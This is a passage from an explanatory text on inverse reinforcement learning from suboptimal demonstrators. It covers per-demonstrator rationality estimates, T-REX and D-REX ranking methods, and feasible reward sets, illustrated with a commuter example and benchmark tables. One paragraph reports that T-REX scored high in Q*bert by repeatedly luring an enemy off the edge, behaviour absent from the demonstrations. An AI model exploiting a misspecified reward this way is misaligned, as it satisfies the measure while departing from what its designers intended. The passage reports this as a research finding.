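| Boltzmann noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either standard model. When no rewards were known, skipping the initial training on an optimal agent reduced the score from 86.4% to 2.6%, as we would expect if many combinations of planner and reward fit the same behaviour.

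Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner beat both learned planners for all six of these demonstrators, even when it assumed the wrong bias, but it did far worse for most of the noisy demonstrators. In these grids, ignoring random errors therefore did much more harm than ignoring systematic ones.

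The scoring partly explains this. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent can score well just by finding the best square and staying there, and that a biased demonstrator often reaches that square eventually. By contrast, the driver who doesn't know route A never takes it.

All the demonstrators were programs, and each kept the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a driver may know every shortcut near home but only one road near the office.

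## Learning when every demonstrator is suboptimal

Suppose a journey to work has five stages, and at each stage a shortcut saves a minute over the main road. Five drivers make the journey, and each knows a different shortcut. They all want to arrive soon, but each misses four shortcuts and so loses four minutes per trip. Nobody drives the best route, which uses all five shortcuts.

An observer who pools their trips sees the drivers take the main road 80% of the time at every stage. With minutes as the only feature, the exponential trajectory model fits a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39 points, for each *extra* minute. Under this reward, the trip with no shortcuts is best and the trip with all five is worst. More trips by the same drivers would make the observer more confident in this ranking.

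Kim and colleagues trace the problem to maximum likelihood, which tends to assign a high reward to whatever people do often. This does little harm when the best action is also the most common, as it was for the original commuter, but here the best action is rare at every stage.

A policy that matched the five drivers' feature counts would lose four minutes per trip, just as the drivers do. An assistant that chose the best route under the fitted reward would lose five minutes, because the reward has the wrong sign.

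### A separate β for each demonstrator

If some demonstrators are better than others, the observer could try to give the good ones more influence. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators share one true reward, with weights θ, but that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version of it:

P(τ | demonstrator i) ∝ exp(βᵢ (θ + εᵢ)·f(τ))

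Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person chooses, and εᵢ is a bias in how the person values each feature. (The formula is for actions with certain results. For uncertain ones, they use the soft action values of maximum causal entropy.) The slope of the log-likelihood for the shared weights is

Σ βᵢ × (observed feature counts of i − expected feature counts of i)

so a mismatch with a careless person's trips moves the shared reward less than a mismatch with a careful person's. The method also estimates each βᵢ. It raises βᵢ when the person's trips earn more than the model expects, under the reward it thinks the person is following, and lowers it when they earn less.

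Suppose the commuter with 70, 25 and 5 trips has a careless neighbour with 40, 36 and 24. Pooling their trips gives an estimated penalty of 0.27 points per minute. Fitting a separate β for each person, with the commuter's fixed at 1, keeps the penalty at 0.60 and gives the neighbour a β of about 0.17.

But β measures consistency, and people can be consistently wrong. In a town with only routes A and B, one driver might take A on 99% of trips while ten others always take B because they have never heard of A. If A is the better route, the model fits those ten best with a β of zero, which makes each of their trips a coin toss. If B is better, a very high β explains all their trips perfectly, and only the first driver has to be treated as random. The second explanation is far more likely. So even if A is actually better, the estimated β will be very high for the ten drivers who don't know about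 it and zero for the one who usually takes it.

The biases εᵢ account for consistent errors, but they bring back an old ambiguity. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the likelihood allows a shared reward of zero with a completely separate reward for each person. They therefore penalise large biases when they use neural networks. The penalty favours a shared reward close to what most people seem to want, so it removes one driver's quirk but not a mistake shared by ten of eleven drivers. They do not guarantee finding the true reward, because other rewards also maximise the likelihood.

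Their experiments mostly use conditions that suit the method. In a grid world, they generated five demonstrators at a time from their own formula and drew each one's biases independently, so the biases tended to cancel out. Over 121 combinations of noise and bias, the method improved on maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3%. In two simulated control tasks with three noisy and biased demonstrators, it scored 1.55 and 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.97 and 0.68 times for IQ-Learn, the method it builds on.

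Another experiment combined recordings of an expert program with recordings of skilled human players in two Atari games. In Space Invaders, adding the human games raised the new method's score from 768 to 910, while IQ-Learn stayed at about 755. The human games were recorded in web browsers, with different colours and timing, and were almost useless alone. This shows that the method can benefit from poor data when expert data is also available, which is an easier problem than learning without an expert.

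### Learning from rankings

People who can't do a task well can often tell a better attempt from a worse one. Suppose that nobody takes route A, and the record has 40 trips on B and 60 on C. The average trip takes 13.4 minutes, longer than the 12-minute average for a driver who picks each of the three routes equally often, so fitting the exponential model to these trips implies that the drivers prefer long trips. If one of the drivers says that B is better than C, the observer can instead infer that they prefer shorter trips, and that A would be better still.

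Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model* of comparisons:

P(τ₂ ranks above τ₁) = exp(R(τ₂)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)))

This is the exponential trajectory model with only two trajectories, so Z has two terms and needs no sampling. At one point per minute, the probability that B ranks above C is 98.2%. Each trajectory's place in the ranking now matters, but how often it appears in the record does not. A reward of zero gives every comparison a probability of one half, so a single ranked pair rules out that degenerate solution.

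T-REX works as follows:

1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Pick two of them at random and take a short clip from each.
3. Adjust a neural network, which gives each moment a reward, so that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration has the higher total.
4. Repeat for thousands of pairs.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward by reinforcement learning.

The clips turn a dozen demonstrations into thousands of training examples, but some of the labels are wrong because a good game can include stretches of bad play. In most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also made sure that the clip from the better game never started earlier than the other clip. This encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses, an assumption similar to the one Finn and colleagues made for robot movements.

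They took 12 demonstrations of each game from a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. The last column gives the average score of the best of three trained programs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
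| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight games. But a high score doesn't always mean it learned the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of new playthroughs poorly, and the program succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long, close matches.

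The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues asked people online to compare videos of the Atari games, the answers matched the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. In simulated movement tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked a learning program's attempts by date, assuming that later ones were better, and this usually worked about as well as the true ranking. An observer could likewise rank the trips of a commuter who is still trying out routes by date.

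Rankings can't help with the five drivers, who tie because they all lose four minutes. Even when some drivers are better than others, the number of comparisons can distort the reward, much as the number of trips does. Kim and colleagues give an example that fits the commuter's routes. One driver always takes A, two take B on 95% of trips and A on the rest, and a fourth always takes C. A judge correctly ranks each of the first three above the fourth, but doesn't compare the three with one another. If the rewards for the three routes can't be negative and must add up to one, the best fit gives the entire reward to B, because two comparisons favour B and only one favours A. If the judge had also compared the first driver with the other two, the best fit would have given the entire reward to A.

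### Making trajectories worse on purpose

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and many recordings come without any judgement of quality. In Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the ranking is automatic. Their method, D-REX, creates worse trajectories and uses the way it made them as the ranking:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
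2. Run the copy with several levels of added noise, so that it takes more and more random actions.
3. Label each trajectory as better than any that had more noise.
4. Learn a reward from these labels with T-REX, then train a new policy on it.

Relative entropy IRL also generates bad trajectories, but only to estimate Z, whereas D-REX uses them as evidence about the reward. If a feature becomes rarer as the noise increases, the demonstrator probably wanted it, and if it becomes more common, the demonstrator was probably avoiding it. A feature that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

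Brown and colleagues report that D-REX can do much better than the demonstrator in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, without any human rankings. They also prove a condition that guarantees an improvement. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return must exceed

(largest difference in feature counts between the new policy and the best one) + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

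when the weights are scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and reward errors of up to 0.01 in each state, the last term is two points. The guarantee therefore covers only demonstrators who are bad enough to leave room for these errors.

Adding noise to a consistent mistake can make it look like a preference, as the driver who always takes B shows. The copy also takes B every day, and with full noise it takes the three routes equally often. From comparisons of clean and noisy trips, T-REX learns that B is better than C, which is true, and that B is better than A, which is false. If minutes are the only feature, the best fit to both labels is a reward that falls by 0.43 points per minute, because C is four minutes slower than B and A is only one minute faster. The new policy then takes A and beats the demonstrator. But if the observer adds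 a feature for the bakery on route B, a large enough bakery reward fits both labels, and the new policy goes back to B.

Noise can also improve behaviour. A copy of the five drivers takes each shortcut 20% of the time, while a random driver takes it 50% of the time and loses only 2.5 minutes per trip. D-REX would label the random trips as worse and learn that shortcuts are bad. It explicitly assumes that the demonstrations are better than random and that performance falls as noise increases, which rules this case out. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall as noise increases in more complex tasks.

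### Suboptimal experts alongside an optimal one

All the methods above return a reward that fits best under some model of behaviour or judgement. An observer can avoid such a model by keeping the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward the evidence allows. If one optimal expert always takes A, the set contains every reward that makes A at least as good as B and C, however large the gaps.

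Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add demonstrators who are known to be worse than the expert by no more than a stated amount. Their example is a racing team that has recordings of professionals, test drivers and newcomers, and knows roughly how good each driver is.

Suppose the observer knows that the original commuter loses at most half a point per trip compared with the expert. Writing g for the gap between A and another route, this means

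0.25 × g(B) + 0.05 × g(C) ≤ 0.5

Neither gap can be negative, so B is at most 2 points worse than A, and C is at most 10 points worse. If another driver always takes C and loses at most 5 points, then C is at most 5 points worse than A. These bounds hold as long as the stated losses are correct, and the observer needs neither β nor an explanation of why the drivers leave route A.

A suboptimal expert is most useful when it behaves differently from the optimal expert but does nearly as well. A second driver who always takes A adds nothing, and neither does one who takes C if the stated limit on the loss is larger than any loss that could occur. The limits are also looser for actions the expert rarely takes, such as taking C, which the commuter did five times.

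Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating this smaller set requires at least as much data as estimating the set for a single expert, and can require much more when the suboptimal experts take some actions only rarely. When those experts are close enough to optimal, sampling every state and action equally often needs about as little data as any method could.

### Limits on each demonstrator's loss

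Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. They keep a reward if, for every demonstrator k,

best possible return − return of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ

where εₖ is now a stated upper limit on that person's loss. These conditions are linear in the reward and a set of helper values for the states, so standard linear programming software can search the whole set.

This solves the problem of the ten drivers who always take B. Suppose the gap between the routes is at most one point, and the observer knows only that the good driver loses at most 0.01 points and each of the others at most one. The good driver's limit rules out any reward under which B is better than A by more than about 0.01 points. The other limits rule out nothing. Adding a thousand more drivers on B would change nothing, because they would only repeat a limit that is already there. In a likelihood, however, each extra driver adds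 evidence for B, so ten of them would be just enough to tip the estimate towards B even if the observer set β to 5 for the good driver and 0.5 for the others.

Kim and colleagues prove that a likelihood with βs fixed in advance can always fail in this way, however small the good driver's losses are. Their proof doesn't cover Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates the βs, but that method has a different problem with these drivers.

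Adding a demonstrator shrinks the feasible set if some reward still in the set would make that demonstrator lose more than the stated limit. Otherwise, the set stays the same. Kim and colleagues also prove two guarantees about how close the remaining rewards come to making the truly best behaviour optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has small stated losses. The second doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but it does require that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly exact limit that rules it out.

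The five drivers don't meet this last condition. If each loses at most four points, the set contains the true reward, but also a false one that favours the main road at every stage. Under the false reward, each driver's only mistake is taking the one shortcut they know, so that reward easily satisfies every limit.

The observer must then choose among the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse. If the baseline is a driver who uses no shortcuts, the only solution for the five drivers is the correct value of exactly one point for each shortcut. Kim and colleagues suggest random behaviour as a baseline when nothing better is available. For the five drivers, that baseline would make each shortcut four points *worse* than the main road, because random drivers use more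 shortcuts than the five do. The inferred reward can therefore depend on the baseline, and an observer needs to know something about the true reward to choose a bad enough one.

### Tests without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In Case 1, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the twentieth demonstrator knew them all and was optimal. In Case 2, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from everyone else's, much like the five drivers. The table shows the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, over 20 random maps. A loss of zero means the learned reward makes that policy optimal.

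| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Case 1 | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Case 2 | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Case 2 | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Case 2 is the more important result, because the demonstrators together covered more of the map without getting any better. The feasible-set method learned a much better reward from the added coverage, while maximum entropy IRL hardly improved. However, a constant reward would also score zero on this measure, since it makes every policy optimal, so a low score doesn't show that the learned reward ranks good behaviour above bad.

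A second test does check this. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer is a list of calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They then measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool name. This win rate averaged 0.702 for the feasible-set method and 0.323 for maximum entropy IRL, which did worse than guessing. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

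This comparison is not quite fair, because only the feasible-set method was given a baseline answer, labelled as bad, in which every tool name was "unknown". The demonstrations given to maximum entropy IRL contained "unknown" more often than the right tool, and nothing marked it as a mistake. Some of the difference between the two methods must come from the extra information in the baseline, and the test can't show how much.

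The rival method also had β fixed at 1 in both tests. In the grid world, the rewards couldn't change scale to compensate for a wrong β, because Kim and colleagues require them to add up to one. If two actions were equal except that one immediately earned the whole point and the other earned nothing, a demonstrator with β at 1 would choose the better one only 73% of the time. A version that estimated β might have done better, at least in Case 1, where the demonstrators differed in skill.

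The main practical difficulty is setting the limits. Kim and colleagues used 0.1 for every demonstrator in both tests, and suggest that an observer who doesn't know the losses should start with generous limits and tighten them while checking performance on separate data. Bad rewards stay in the set if the limits are too generous, and the true reward can be removed if they are too strict. If the observer wrongly believed that a driver who always takes B loses at most 0.1 points, they would rule out every reward that puts A more than 0.1 points ahead, including the reward based on one point per minute. A racing team can get its limits from lap times, but nobody has measured how much most people driving to work lose by their own standards.
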